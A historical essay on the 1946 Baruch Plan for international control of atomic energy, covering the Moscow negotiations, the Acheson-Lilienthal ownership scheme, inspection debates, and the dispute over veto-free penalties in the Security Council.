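# The Soviet rejection of the Baruch Plan: veto, sanctions and the order of disarmament

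## How atomic energy came before the United Nations in 1946

The Baruch Plan was an American proposal of June 1946 to place atomic energy under international control. Bernard Baruch, a financier who had advised several presidents, presented it to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission (UNAEC), which the UN had created that January to propose ways to limit atomic energy to peaceful uses. An international body, the Authority, would own or control every atomic activity that could lead to a bomb. States that broke the rules would face punishment that no great power could veto. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, would give them up once the controls worked. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on the bomb first and controls afterwards, and it refused to weaken its veto in the UN Security Council. By 1948 the talks were deadlocked, and in August 1949 the Soviet Union tested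 its own bomb.

Historians know the episode mainly as an early part of the Cold War. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, examine it with artificial intelligence in mind. They see it as a rare moment when influential people in a state with a monopoly on a new technology seriously considered giving up that monopoly.

### One industry for reactors and bombs

Natural uranium is a mixture of two main isotopes, forms of an element that differ slightly in weight. Uranium-235 makes up less than one per cent of it and readily sustains a chain reaction, in which each splitting atom releases neutrons that split further atoms. A plant that separates uranium-235 from the more common uranium-238 can produce mildly enriched fuel for a reactor. With more rounds of separation, the same kind of plant can produce highly enriched uranium for a bomb.

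Reactors provide a second route to the bomb. Some of the uranium-238 in a working reactor absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium, which chemists can extract and which also sustains a chain reaction. As Summerscales (2026) points out in *The Race to Nonproliferation*, anyone able to build a reactor for electricity could therefore build one to make plutonium for weapons. Uranium or plutonium that can sustain such a reaction is called fissile material. Thorium, a third metal, offered another route, because neutrons convert it into another fissile form of uranium. That fact was still secret in 1946. According to Wu (1972), in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the US Congress, the American report of that year proposed keeping thorium out of reactors without explaining why.

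Power and weapons programmes used the same mines, the same early processing and much of the same later plant. For most of the process, they differed only in the owner's intention. A treaty that banned only finished bombs would therefore have left every signatory free to build up the means of making them. Banning the technology itself would have closed that gap, but it would also have meant giving up electricity, research and any other benefits of atomic energy. For this reason, Zaidi and Dafoe write, the planners of the 1940s did not regard a simple ban as an option. The benefits were still largely hypothetical, and the economic value of atomic energy remained unclear throughout these years, but no government was ready to give up the prospect of them. Planners instead looked for arrangements that would let the peaceful industry grow while some authority monitored or owned it.

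### The Security Council and the veto

The UN Charter of June 1945 gives the Security Council the main responsibility for international peace. In 1946 the Council had eleven members. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China were permanent members, and the General Assembly elected the other six for limited terms. Procedural decisions needed any seven votes. Decisions of substance also needed seven, but these had to include the votes of all five permanent members, so any one of the five could defeat a decision alone, a power known as the veto.

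The veto in the Security Council applies to the Council's strongest powers, including economic sanctions and military action. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on recommending a peaceful settlement, but not when it votes on enforcement, so a permanent member can veto measures against itself. This was a problem for an atomic treaty from the start, because the states most able to build bombs in the 1940s included those that held the veto.

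Washington had wanted the veto as firmly as Moscow, though Americans later came to think of it as a Soviet device. After the First World War, the US Senate had refused to join the League of Nations, in large part because opponents feared that the League could draw American forces into a war without the consent of Congress. Franklin Roosevelt's administration wanted to avoid another such defeat. With a veto, it could assure the Senate that no majority of foreign governments could commit American troops or impose sanctions on the United States. American officials drafted the Charter's voting formula, which Roosevelt took to the Yalta conference in February 1945 and Stalin accepted there.

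Stalin had his own reason for wanting the veto. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, most members of the General Assembly were closer to the United States than to the Soviet Union. The Assembly decided by majority, but in the Security Council the Soviet Union could use its veto to block a decision even when it was outvoted. When Baruch asked in 1946 for punishments that no country could veto, he was asking the Soviet Union to give up its one sure protection in the organisation. He was also asking the United States to set aside, for atomic matters, a safeguard it had written itself.

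### The Three Nation Declaration and the Moscow trade

American officials expected to lose their atomic monopoly but disagreed about how soon. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two scientists who advised the president, estimated in 1945 that the Soviet Union would need three to four years to build a bomb. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, thought twenty years more likely. Wu observes that Bush and Conant were right.

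On 15 November 1945 President Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada, the three countries that had worked on the bomb together, issued the Three Nation Declaration (Truman Library, 1945). They offered to exchange basic science with any country that would do the same. They withheld the details of industrial application, arguing that military and industrial uses depended largely on the same methods, but promised to share them "just as soon as effective enforceable safeguards" against destructive use were possible. They also proposed a UN commission to extend the exchange of science, ensure that atomic energy was used only for peaceful purposes, eliminate atomic weapons from national armaments, and devise safeguards, "by way of inspection and other means", to protect states that kept the rules from states that broke them.

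Under the eighth paragraph of the declaration, the commission's work "should proceed by separate stages", each of which was to build enough confidence for the next to begin. The three leaders gave as examples a wide exchange of scientists and information, followed by a full survey of the world's raw materials, but they did not say at which stage the American bombs would be dealt with.

The next step was to bring in the Soviet Union. James Byrnes, the American Secretary of State, arranged to meet his British and Soviet counterparts, Ernest Bevin and Vyacheslav Molotov, in Moscow in mid-December. He brought a plan for a commission that would answer to the General Assembly but have the same members as the Security Council, plus Canada. Addison, the British minister for the Dominions, sent the plan to the Commonwealth governments on 19 December in *Addison to Commonwealth Government* (1945).

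Wu credits Soviet initiative at Moscow for the commission's tie to the Security Council. But according to the British minutes in the State Department's *Record of Conversation* (1945), Bevin privately made two suggestions to Byrnes on 17 December, before Molotov had seen any American paper on the subject. He suggested adding the paragraph on stages to the proposal and having the commission report to the Security Council. Byrnes replied that the Russians could use the veto in the Security Council, and that reporting to the Assembly would avoid this, but he agreed to think about it.

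Five days later Molotov accepted the American scheme with one change. His amendments, recorded in the State Department's *United States Delegation Minutes, Sixth Formal Session* (1945), attached the commission to the Security Council and had it "work under its direction". The ministers argued over those words at the Kremlin on 23 December. By then Byrnes was ready to let the commission report to the Council, but not to put it under the Council's direction. He said that a commission made up of the same states as the Council might be unable to act without the Council's positive orders, and that a body that could only recommend needed no direction anyway. Molotov answered that security was the most important side of atomic energy, that the Charter made the Council responsible for security, and that nobody would understand why the ministers had bypassed it. Bevin proposed that the Council could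 send the commission special instructions on matters affecting security, and Byrnes agreed. Molotov still wanted the commission under the Council's direction. According to the State Department's *United States Delegation Minutes of an Informal Meeting* (1945), he then asked whether everyone agreed that the Council had the primary responsibility for security questions. Byrnes and Bevin said they did, and that Bevin's proposal already recognised it.

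At the start of the meeting, Byrnes had also asked for the paragraph on stages. Molotov had replied that this was new and he would have to consider it, then moved straight on to the Council. That evening, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, by the United States Delegation* (1945), Stalin told Byrnes that he had accepted nine-tenths of the American proposal and asked for only one-tenth in return. Stalin and Byrnes agreed that they had few substantive differences and left the wording to Byrnes and Molotov.

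The communiqué of 27 December contained both halves of the bargain. The Council "shall issue directions to the Commission in matters affecting security", and the commission would be accountable to it on those matters. This was firmer than Bevin's formula, which had only authorised the Council to send instructions in appropriate cases, and narrower than Molotov's, which had put all the commission's work under the Council. Near the end came the sentence on separate stages. U.S. Army Forces, Pacific's *Incoming Message to CINCAFPAC* (1945), the cable that carried the communiqué to General MacArthur's headquarters, shows that the ministers kept the principle of stages but dropped the two examples from November and did not say what any stage would be.

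This text already contained the grounds for both later disputes. The Soviet Union could say from then on that the West had agreed to treat atomic security as the business of the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The United States could say that the Soviet Union had agreed to move step by step, with confidence established before each new step. Both readings were honest, but neither was secure, because the two clauses strictly governed only a commission that would study the problem and make recommendations. They did not settle who would punish a state that broke a future treaty, or at which step the United States would scrap its bombs. Molotov's argument on 23 December was broader than the clause it produced. By its logic, if the Council had to direct a mere study because the subject was security, it had a far stronger claim to decide on punishment, and Byrnes and Bevin had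 accepted the premise.

The General Assembly adopted the Moscow text as its first resolution on 24 January 1946. The UN General Assembly's voting record, *Establishment of a Commission to Deal with the Problems Raised* (1946), shows 47 votes in favour and none against, with four members not voting. The UNAEC began with twelve members. Eleven were that year's Security Council members: the five permanent members and Australia, Brazil, Egypt, Mexico, the Netherlands and Poland. The twelfth was Canada, which had uranium and had taken part in the wartime project.

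### The American report and the American negotiator

The United States now had a commission to negotiate in but no plan to put before it. In January Byrnes asked a committee under Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, to produce a policy. Its other members were Bush, Conant, Groves and John McCloy, a former Assistant Secretary of War. The committee got technical advice from a five-man Board of Consultants under David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a large public power company. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, supplied the Board's central idea, an international Authority that would itself own and run the dangerous parts of the industry. The resulting Acheson-Lilienthal report of March 1946 was presented as "a place to begin" rather than a finished plan. It left out what would happen to a state that broke the agreement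 because, according to the Department of Energy, its drafters did not want terms that suggested mistrust of the Soviet Union.

On 17 March, the day Acheson's committee sent the report to Byrnes, Truman asked Baruch to represent the United States on the UNAEC. Baruch was seventy-five, rich, and trusted by both parties, and Truman chose him largely because he could reassure Congress. Senators had pressed Truman for assurances that he would release no atomic information before adequate safeguards existed, and the discovery of a Soviet spy ring in Canada early in 1946 had made them more wary. Wu reports that the chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee promised to confirm Baruch without a hearing once Baruch had put in writing that there would be no treaty or disclosure without safeguards, and no agreement of any kind without the consent of Congress.

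Baruch did not want to present other people's work. He resented the State Department's publication of the Acheson-Lilienthal report in late March, because the public might take the report for settled policy and see him as a mere "messenger boy". After meeting Truman and Byrnes, he was satisfied that his own views would count, although Truman and Baruch later disagreed about how much power he had received. Acheson's committee and the Board of Consultants declined to stay on under him, partly to remain free to criticise him in public. John Hancock, a banker on Baruch's team, was not sorry, because he thought that scientists brought the rigidity of their profession into politics and negotiation.

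The quarrel affected the substance of the American position. Baruch kept the Authority more or less as Oppenheimer's group had designed it, but he added penalties that could not be vetoed. The group had chosen to leave punishment out, and Baruch's addition would conflict more directly than any other American demand with the Soviet understanding of the Moscow trade.

### The two proposals of June 1946

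On 14 June Baruch presented the UNAEC with a plan for an Authority that would own or control all atomic activity dangerous to world security and would license and inspect the rest. Violators would face punishment that no permanent member could veto. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after the control system was working.

On 19 June Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed a convention that would outlaw the production and use of atomic weapons and require states to destroy existing ones within three months. Committees of the UNAEC would work on scientific exchange and on ways to make states comply, and the veto would stay as it was.

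Most members of the UNAEC sided with the United States, and their version of its proposal became known as the majority plan. The commission continued for several years after any real prospect of agreement had gone. The General Assembly then dissolved it in a resolution reproduced in the United Nations' *Political and Security Questions* and gave its work to a new Disarmament Commission.

| Date | Event |
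|---|---|
| 6 and 9 August 1945 | The United States drops atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki |
| 15 November 1945 | The United States, Britain and Canada issue the Three Nation Declaration |
| 16–26 December 1945 | The American, British and Soviet foreign ministers meet in Moscow and agree on a UN commission |
| 24 January 1946 | The General Assembly creates the UNAEC |
| March 1946 | Truman appoints Baruch; the State Department publishes the Acheson-Lilienthal report |
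| 14 June 1946 | Baruch presents the American proposal |
| 19 June 1946 | Gromyko presents the Soviet counterproposal |
| 31 December 1946 | The UNAEC adopts its first report by ten votes to none; the Soviet Union and Poland abstain |
| September 1947 | The second report passes with ten votes; the Soviet Union votes against and Poland abstains |
| May 1948 | The third report declares an impasse |
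| Summer 1948 | The Soviet Union vetoes a Security Council resolution approving the three reports |
| 4 November 1948 | The General Assembly endorses the majority plan by 40 votes to 6, with 4 abstentions |
| 29 August 1949 | The Soviet Union tests its first atomic bomb; Truman announces the test on 23 September |
| November 1949 | The General Assembly suspends the UNAEC's work |
| 11 January 1952 | The General Assembly dissolves the UNAEC |

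## International ownership and inspection of atomic plants

The Board of Consultants designed most of the Authority in Baruch's plan. The board's Acheson-Lilienthal report, formally *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), divided atomic work into dangerous activities, which only the Authority could carry out, and safe ones, which would be left to nations and private firms. An activity counted as dangerous if it solved any of the three main problems in making a bomb: finding the raw material, producing enough fissile material of the right quality, and turning that material into a weapon. Uranium mining was therefore classed as dangerous, although a country with only a mine is years away from a bomb.

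### From the mine to the reactor

The Authority would own the world's useful deposits of uranium and thorium or control them through leases. It would send geologists to look for new deposits, run the mines and refineries, and hold the stocks. It would sell by-products such as radium and vanadium through ordinary commercial channels.

The Authority would also take over the plants that made fissile material and build any later ones. The United States had separation plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and plutonium reactors at Hanford, Washington. Hanford's reactors ran too cool to generate electricity, so one of the Authority's first research tasks would be to design hotter ones. The Authority would have a monopoly on research into atomic explosives, because the Board thought that an agency ignorant of the newest ways to make a bomb would miss the signs that someone was making one.

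Nations could use radioactive tracers freely in medicine and industry. They could also get licences to run small research reactors and, some years later, power stations. The Authority would own the fuel and lease it out, and the lease would give the Authority's engineers the right to visit. They would also review the design of each power reactor, partly to make sure that nobody could secretly insert uranium or thorium to breed new fissile material. The Board calculated that for every kilowatt generated by national reactors, the Authority's reactors would have to generate about one more in making the fuel. About half of the world's atomic electricity would have come from an international monopoly.

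The Board also had to decide where to put the plants. In 1946 the big ones were all in the United States, so other countries had to trust American intentions or start secret programmes of their own. The Board proposed to distribute the Authority's plants and stockpiles to keep a "strategic balance" among nations, and to write the distribution into the treaty. No international guard could defend a plant against the country around it, but if one country seized the plants on its soil, its rivals would have similar plants on theirs. The Board relied on this balance to deter seizures, whereas Baruch would later demand penalties. But the balance protected only countries that had such plants, and the Board did not say which countries those would be.

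### The case against inspection alone

The Board first tried to make a system of inspection work, under which nations would keep their own mines and reactors, promise not to make bombs, and admit inspectors. It gave this up more for political and organisational reasons than for technical ones.

A state could divert material at any stage, so inspectors would have to watch every stage. A single gaseous diffusion plant, in which pumps force uranium gas through porous barriers to separate the isotopes, would need about 300 inspectors. They would check instruments and accounts, question people of every rank, and keep track of where scientists worked. Barnard and colleagues expected Americans to resent this as much as anyone. They also doubted that good scientists would take such a job, and compared the likely recruits to the squads that had enforced Prohibition. Without good scientists, the inspectorate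 would fall behind and could not search intelligently for factories that worked on principles its staff had never heard of. Countries with their own reactors would also suspect one another, and this suspicion would give them a reason to start secret programmes.

Under international ownership, only the Authority could run plutonium reactors, so any national one would be a violation whatever its owner intended. If nations were allowed to run them, an inspector would have to prove that a particular reactor served a military purpose. The same applies to mines. The Board called the opening of a mine by anyone but the Authority a "red light", which would come early enough for other countries to respond.

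This argument is good for large, visible things but much weaker for a few kilograms of plutonium missing from one of the Authority's own plants, where the cause might be theft or an accounting error. Someone would also still have to find any forbidden mine. The Board hoped to avoid systematic inspection of industry, but it made an exception for raw materials because the Authority's geologists would need the right to return to any region when new knowledge made another survey worthwhile. To enter a suspected plant elsewhere, the Authority might have to present its grounds to a body such as the International Court, which could then ask the government to allow entry.

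The scheme also depended on uranium being scarce enough to police. According to Summerscales, geologists had found so much of it by the 1950s that controlling the mines was no longer practical.

### What Baruch changed

Baruch asked for "managerial control or ownership" of the dangerous activities, which would have let the Authority run a plant it did not own. He made a larger change to mining. Fred Searls, a mining executive on his team, thought it impractical for an international body to own the world's mines, and Baruch asked instead for "dominion" over uranium and thorium, in a form that could vary from deposit to deposit. In December 1946 the UNAEC majority went further and did not require the Authority to own mines or ore still in the ground. It proposed controls from the moment the ore was removed.

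The change made the plan easier for mining countries to accept, but it weakened the Board's main argument. If a nation may lawfully mine uranium, a working mine is no longer proof of a violation, and inspectors must go back to weighing ore and checking where it goes.

Baruch also wanted more access, asking for "adequate ingress and egress" for the Authority's representatives so that they could enter and leave countries to do their work. In the UN Atomic Energy Commission's *Report to the Security Council* (1946), the majority turned this into "unimpeded rights of ingress, egress, and access" throughout every participating country, free from interference by national or local officials. Inspectors would still generally need demonstrable grounds for suspicion before entering an ordinary factory, but not before visiting a mine in a region likely to contain uranium.

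### Denaturing

The Board could offer power stations to nations only because it expected to denature their fuel. Denaturing meant mixing fissile material with another isotope of the same element, so that the mixture would still run a reactor but would not readily explode. Isotopes of an element have the same chemical properties, so ordinary chemistry could not remove the added isotope. The Board estimated that a country diverting the fuel from one such station might need two or three years to make a few bombs.

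Because the technical details were secret, public discussion soon exaggerated the safety of denaturing. On 9 April 1946 the State Department (1946) released a statement by twelve scientists from the bomb project, including Oppenheimer. They wrote that some denatured material would still make a bomb, though a much weaker one. A country could also reverse the process with separation plants like those at Oak Ridge but smaller. Building the plants and processing enough material for a significant number of bombs would probably take one to three years, or only some months if the country already had the plants. The scientists thought it unwise to count on even a year's delay without reasonable assurance that no such plants existed. The value of denaturing therefore depended on a successful search for hidden plants.

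Denaturing, which means adding an isotope to make material unsuitable for bombs, has since proved more effective for uranium than for plutonium. Diluting uranium-235 with enough uranium-238 prevents a practical bomb until someone enriches the mixture again, and most nuclear power stations now run on such fuel. But much of the work of enrichment has already been done in making that fuel. For plutonium, the obvious isotope to use was plutonium-240, which builds up when fuel stays in a reactor for a long time. It emits stray neutrons that can start the chain reaction too early and weaken the explosion. Weapon designers found ways around this. In 1962 the United States exploded a device made with reactor-grade plutonium, a test it made public in 1977.

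The Board had warned that the division between safe and dangerous activities would change. If denaturing failed, more activities would count as dangerous, and the Authority would have to run more of each country's power industry. That would have made the plan even harder to accept for a government that objected to foreign managers.

### The UNAEC's scientists and their evidence

In July 1946 the delegates to the UN Atomic Energy Commission asked its Scientific and Technical Committee whether effective control was possible. The committee's chairman replied on 27 September in the commission's *Report of the Chairman of the Scientific and Technical Committee* (1946).

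The committee's scientists had used only the pre-war literature and what governments, chiefly the American one, had published since Hiroshima. Many of the newer statements lacked the experimental detail scientists normally expect. The committee accepted them because they agreed with pre-war physics, but added that undisclosed discoveries might change some of its findings.

It then went through the industry stage by stage. Mines handle so much ore that inspectors could probably follow any significant quantity. Chemical plants normally lose some material in processing, so a thief could disguise theft as normal loss. The greatest danger was at the plants that produce concentrated fuel, because the product is small in bulk and even the managers might struggle to keep track of it. Anyone who obtained it could make bombs in small installations that would be extremely difficult to discover.

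The committee found no basis in the available facts for supposing that effective control was "not technologically feasible". It did not address political feasibility or recommend a system, so its conclusion favoured neither ownership nor inspection. But the Soviet member, Professor Alexandrov, had signed it, and The Spectator's *Towards Atomic Control* (1946) took his signature as the first sign that Russian policy might be changing.

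Over the autumn the delegates considered safeguards, with evidence from American, British and Canadian experts. They distinguished inspection, where outsiders check a plant's work, from management, where the Authority gives the daily orders. They concluded that only management would be enough wherever workers prepared or stored concentrated fuel. The same applied to plants that extract plutonium, except those attached to small research reactors. The Board had wanted international operation mainly because it made violations obvious and removed national rivalry. The delegates were more concerned with measurement, because an outsider could not be sure how much fuel a plant had produced.

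### The Soviet objections

Soviet delegates objected to the Authority itself as well as to its inspectors. Gromyko told the Security Council on 5 March 1947 that the Soviet Union could not count on the goodwill of the majority in the controlling body and could not leave the fate of its economy in that majority's hands. This fear was reasonable, because a majority like the one in the UNAEC would have decided where the Authority built reactors, whom it licensed and how much fuel it leased.

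The Soviet state planned its economy centrally, but a large reactor run by foreigners would supply heat and power to Soviet factories outside the planners' control. Barnard and colleagues had asked how an international agency could dispose of so much power inside a national economy. They believed that an answer existed but left it to later negotiators. The majority promised that the Authority would interfere with national economic plans as little as necessary, but the Authority itself would decide how much interference was necessary.

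The presence of foreign staff was itself a problem for the Soviet leaders. Wu cites the historian Adam Ulam, who argued that they regarded Western ignorance of their country as one of their greatest diplomatic assets. By 1947 few people in the West still doubted that it was a police state, but Ulam thought its leaders most needed to hide its weakness after the war, which showed in the scale of the reconstruction ahead and the speed of demobilisation. Inspectors who travelled freely would have seen both.

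### The Soviet inspection scheme of June 1947

Opposition to all inspection was hard to defend in public. On 12 October 1946 Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, warned Molotov and Lavrentii Beria, who ran the Soviet bomb project, that their position was weak because they appeared to reject verification altogether. The position then changed, according to documents from Stalin's files summarised in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. On 7 November Molotov proposed to call for special inspection bodies within the Security Council system. Stalin agreed two days later and asked only that permanent atomic inspection stay separate from the temporary inspection of other arms reductions.

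Gromyko set out the idea in detail on 11 June 1947. Nations would keep their mines and plants, and an international commission, set up within the framework of the Security Council, would inspect them periodically, check stocks, weigh and analyse materials, and ask governments for explanations. If it suspected a breach of the ban on atomic weapons, it could carry out a special investigation. It could make recommendations to governments and to the Security Council but could not run anything itself. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *United Nations Atomic Energy News* (1947) listed inspection, materials accounting and special investigations as the main Soviet proposals.

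| | Acheson-Lilienthal report, March 1946 | UNAEC majority, December 1946 | Soviet scheme, June 1947 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium mines | The Authority owns or leases the deposits and runs the mines | Nations may own mines; the Authority controls ore once it leaves the ground | Nations own and run them; inspectors visit periodically |
| Plants that extract plutonium | The Authority owns and runs them | The Authority manages them, apart from those serving small research reactors | Nations own and run them; inspectors visit periodically |
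| Suspected hidden plants | The Authority shows its grounds, perhaps to an international court | Inspectors enter on demonstrable suspicion, with the help of air and ground surveys | The commission carries out a special investigation on suspicion |

Gromyko's scheme was weakest at finding plants that a government had not declared. It provided for an investigation once suspicion existed, but for little that would raise suspicion, since it included no regular air surveys or resident staff. The majority rejected the scheme in April 1948. Its members argued that periodic inspections could not stop a plant's operators from diverting fuel between visits, and that the Soviet government had ignored what the UNAEC had learned about the technology.

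The criticism was fair, given the finding that even managers might lose track of concentrated fuel. Yet governments later chose something closer to Gromyko's scheme than to Baruch's. In 1957 they founded the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks accounts of nuclear material and inspects plants that remain in national hands. This system had the weakness that the majority predicted. Before the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq ran a secret enrichment programme while inspectors were visiting its declared sites.

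### National quotas

The Board had asked how to keep stocks of fissile material from growing large in one country and small in another. The majority proposed writing national quotas into the treaty, covering both the plants on each country's soil and the material they produced. These quotas would also limit electricity generation. A country short of coal might want many reactors, but each one that made plutonium would add to what its government could seize, so the limit on its power industry would depend on the military balance.

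According to the Wilson Center's summary, a draft directive of November 1948 in Stalin's files told Soviet delegates to treat a quota as useless without a prohibition of atomic weapons, a view the British and Americans did not share. The Soviet position had some logic, because as long as bombs remained legal, a limit on new material would have left the United States with its existing stock and held back everyone else. But a ban without quotas would have let each country stockpile fissile material as supposed fuel and turn it into bombs soon after leaving the treaty.

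### Openness and exposure to attack

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain why rivals often fail to agree on inspection even when both would save money by disarming. Each side needs to see enough to know that the other is not cheating. But what inspectors learn can also help their own government plan an attack or exploit a weakness. An agreement is possible only if some level of openness would reassure one side without endangering the other. Where no such level exists, both continue to arm, even if neither intended to cheat.

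If the Soviet objection in 1946 was that inspection would reveal targets, Soviet officials should have resisted most strongly where it would reveal the most. The majority's plan for finding hidden plants would have revealed many. It called for air and ground surveys, and for periodic government reports on mines and specialised equipment. It also described reports on large construction works and on the biggest producers and users of electricity as desirable. An air force preparing an atomic attack would have wanted much the same information, and only the United States had atomic bombs. The delegates of the UN Atomic Energy Commission conceded that any search good enough to find secret plants would also expose activities unrelated to atomic energy. They proposed restraints on the misuse of what inspectors learned, but these did little to reassure the Soviet government, which did not trust the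 agency that would employ the inspectors.

Alexandrov's behaviour fits the theory fairly well. He had signed the technical report in September, but he declined to take part when the delegates turned to aerial photography and ground surveys. He said the proposals had more to do with economic and other matters than with secret uranium mining. The June 1947 scheme also fits, although it would have opened the declared plants to inspection, and these were obvious targets. Under the Soviet order of steps, the United States would have agreed to destroy its bombs before inspections began, so the inspectors' knowledge would have been less dangerous.

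Fear of attack explains other evidence less well. The objections to foreign managers and to a Western majority concerned control of the Soviet economy, and would have applied even if no country had been able to bomb the Soviet Union. In August 1945 Stalin had also ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and he had reason to keep out surveyors who might find it, whether or not he feared an attack. Alexandrov's refusal of survey flights is consistent with hiding either weakness or a bomb project, so the refusal alone does not show which motive was behind it.

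The Board had chosen international ownership partly to reduce the need for inspectors. But its plan still required a geological survey with access to any region, the kind of inspection most likely to expose Soviet territory. The survey would be among the first steps, while the United States still had its bombs.

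## Punishment without a Security Council veto

The Acheson-Lilienthal report did not say what governments should do if the Authority's engineers and inspectors told them that a state had broken the agreement. Its drafters wanted to avoid any hint of mistrust towards the Soviet Union, and they also thought the subject lay outside their job. Conant had warned the Board of Consultants at the outset that penalties were a matter for the Security Council. According to Wu, one member of the Board later said it would have been presumptuous for technical advisers to make recommendations on such a political question. The Board expected a violation to lead to war, but it did not discuss who would start or run it.

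### The plan as a warning device

The Board's plan would have given other countries time to respond if a government seized one of the Authority's plants. The Board did not intend the Authority to keep a stockpile of bombs, so the government would have a factory and some fuel but no weapon. The Board estimated that the government would need about a year to make enough bombs to be a serious threat, and other countries would learn of the seizure almost at once.

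One of the drafters explained this with an imaginary country, Ruritania, in a passage that Wu quotes. The Authority has supplied a Ruritanian plant with denatured fuel, and the country's ruler decides to remove the denaturant and make a bomb. When the Authority's multinational staff try to check on the plant, he sends soldiers to remove them and seize the plant. Even with good scientists, he needs about a year to make the bomb. The other members of the Authority ask what has happened to their inspectors, get no satisfactory answer, and go to war with conventional weapons. Their aircraft attack the atomic plant first.

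Baruch thought a year was too generous an estimate of the warning time. He put it at "3 months to a year" and expected better technology to shorten it, though Wu found the origin of his figure unclear. His speech of 14 June was more specific: a country starting from nothing might need several years to build a bomb, but one that seized a plant might have a bomb in twelve months, or much sooner if it had prepared in secret. Baruch and the Board therefore nearly agreed about an unprepared seizure, but they differed over how much a state could do in secret before seizing a plant.

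John Hancock raised a more serious doubt after a talk with Oppenheimer at Baruch's home on 5 April. *Memorandum of Conversation*, Hancock's record of the talk, says that Oppenheimer had great faith that the American people would act quickly if a foreign country broke the rules, but Hancock did not share this faith. He wrote that everyone had known Germany and Japan were rearming before the war, and the other powers had not prepared. He doubted that they would have gone to war even with official information. He thought that attacking another country with atomic bombs for breaking an agreement would strain the "moral fibre of America", and he called this the crux of the issue.

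Hancock's doubt mattered more than the length of the warning. Three months might be enough if governments were ready to fight, but without that readiness even a year would be no use. The doubt also applied to Baruch's own remedy, because a treaty that promised punishment would depend on the same governments to carry out the punishment.

### The dispute in Washington

While the American proposal was being prepared, Baruch's team met Acheson's committee and Lilienthal's Board of Consultants to discuss penalties. Both groups unanimously opposed them, apparently because they thought the idea unworkable in the political conditions of the time. Baruch's team complained that the Acheson-Lilienthal report offered only a warning device. Lilienthal agreed that it did, but he, Acheson and others replied that absolute security was unattainable.

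Baruch kept pressing Byrnes for penalties. He knew that they might bring the United States "athwart of the veto power", since the ultimate penalty was war, and he wanted the American people to know how little a warning amounted to. On 24 May he wrote to seven senior officers for advice. The officers disagreed: General Dwight Eisenhower and Admiral Chester Nimitz doubted that sanctions would be effective or acceptable, but General Carl Spaatz of the Army Air Forces supported them. Admiral William Leahy, Truman's chief of staff, wanted "automatic and certain punishment" by a majority vote of the Security Council. Wu found that none of these replies figured in the discussions that settled policy.

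Truman approved both the penalties and the removal of the veto. Two days before the UNAEC opened, Baruch explained the proposal to the Senate's atomic energy committee, and its members seemed to welcome it. *Big Five's Right of Veto*, a newspaper report of 12 June held by Papers Past, presented the veto as the main subject of his testimony.

Wu offers several reasons for Baruch's persistence, one of them personal. Baruch had first wanted to propose disarmament covering all weapons, until Byrnes told him that this would be "a serious mistake" and a senator told him to "stick to his knitting". Wu suggests that Baruch then tried to make the atomic part as secure as he could. This is plausible but hard to test, and mistrust of Moscow is a simpler explanation. American officials thought that the Soviet Union or one of its allies was the most likely violator, and Soviet delegates had used the veto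 often in the Council's first months. An agreement that left the veto in place would have seemed to these officials to exempt the country they were most worried about.

The argument inside the government continued after the speech. Soon after the Moscow embassy sent a telegram on 27 June, James E. Doyle, an assistant to the State Department's Counselor, advised Acheson to confine the talks to the functions of the Authority (Doyle, 1946, *Memorandum by Mr. James E. Doyle*). He thought it unwise to take up enforcement yet. By then Baruch had told the UNAEC that punishment lay "at the very heart of our present security system", so he could not easily put the subject aside.

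### Violations and votes

Baruch's speech listed five violations for which the treaty should fix penalties:

1. possessing or using an atomic bomb illegally;
2. illegally possessing or separating material suitable for a bomb;
3. seizing a plant or other property that the Authority owned or had licensed;
4. wilfully interfering with the Authority's work;
5. setting up or running a dangerous project without a licence, or in breach of one.

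Baruch did not specify the penalties, but said they should be as serious as the nations wished and as immediate and certain as possible. The treaty would make the violations international crimes, and he suggested that the UN could also punish individuals on the principles of the Nuremberg trial, where the Allies were then trying Germany's surviving leaders. But the Allies could try those men only because they had defeated and occupied Germany. Punishing a ruler personally for seizing a plant would usually require a war as well.

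Baruch also argued that the Moscow agreement of December 1945 already implied penalties, because he counted punishment among the safeguards it called for. The Soviet Union relied instead on the agreement's clause about directions from the Security Council.

The American delegation set out the procedure in July, in its third memorandum to the UNAEC. The memorandum divided decisions between the Authority and the Security Council according to how serious they were.

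| Matter | Who would decide | Why no permanent member could block action |
|---|---|---|
| Administration of the control system | The Authority | The Security Council would take no part |
| Lesser breaches | The Authority, with the Security Council enforcing its decisions | The Council would treat enforcement as procedural, and the veto does not apply to procedure |
| Serious violations, including the five on Baruch's list | The Security Council | Signatories would give up the veto on these questions in the treaty |
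| An attack with atomic weapons | The state attacked and its allies | The Charter allows self-defence without a prior vote |

The arrangement in the second row could still have allowed a veto. In 1945 the great powers had declared that the veto applied to the preliminary question of whether a matter was procedural. Unless the treaty settled that question in advance, a permanent member could have vetoed treating a matter as procedural and so kept its veto over the matter itself.

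Wu notes that the serious violations in the third row included virtually every possible breach of the agreement. The list included both a secret bomb factory and a dangerous plant that a government ran in breach of its licence. A dispute over the terms of a licence could thus become a threat to the peace, and the Council could vote on measures up to war without the consent of the country concerned. For a government that expected to be in the minority, accepting this was a much larger concession than giving up the right to protect a country that was making bombs.

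The memorandum also did nothing about delay. Baruch had said in his speech that the bomb "does not wait upon debate," but under his scheme someone would still have to present the evidence to the Council, which would debate it and then need a majority, under its ordinary rule seven votes out of eleven. Without the veto, no single state could block a decision, but the other members could still be slow to reach one.

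### A wider meaning for "armed attack"

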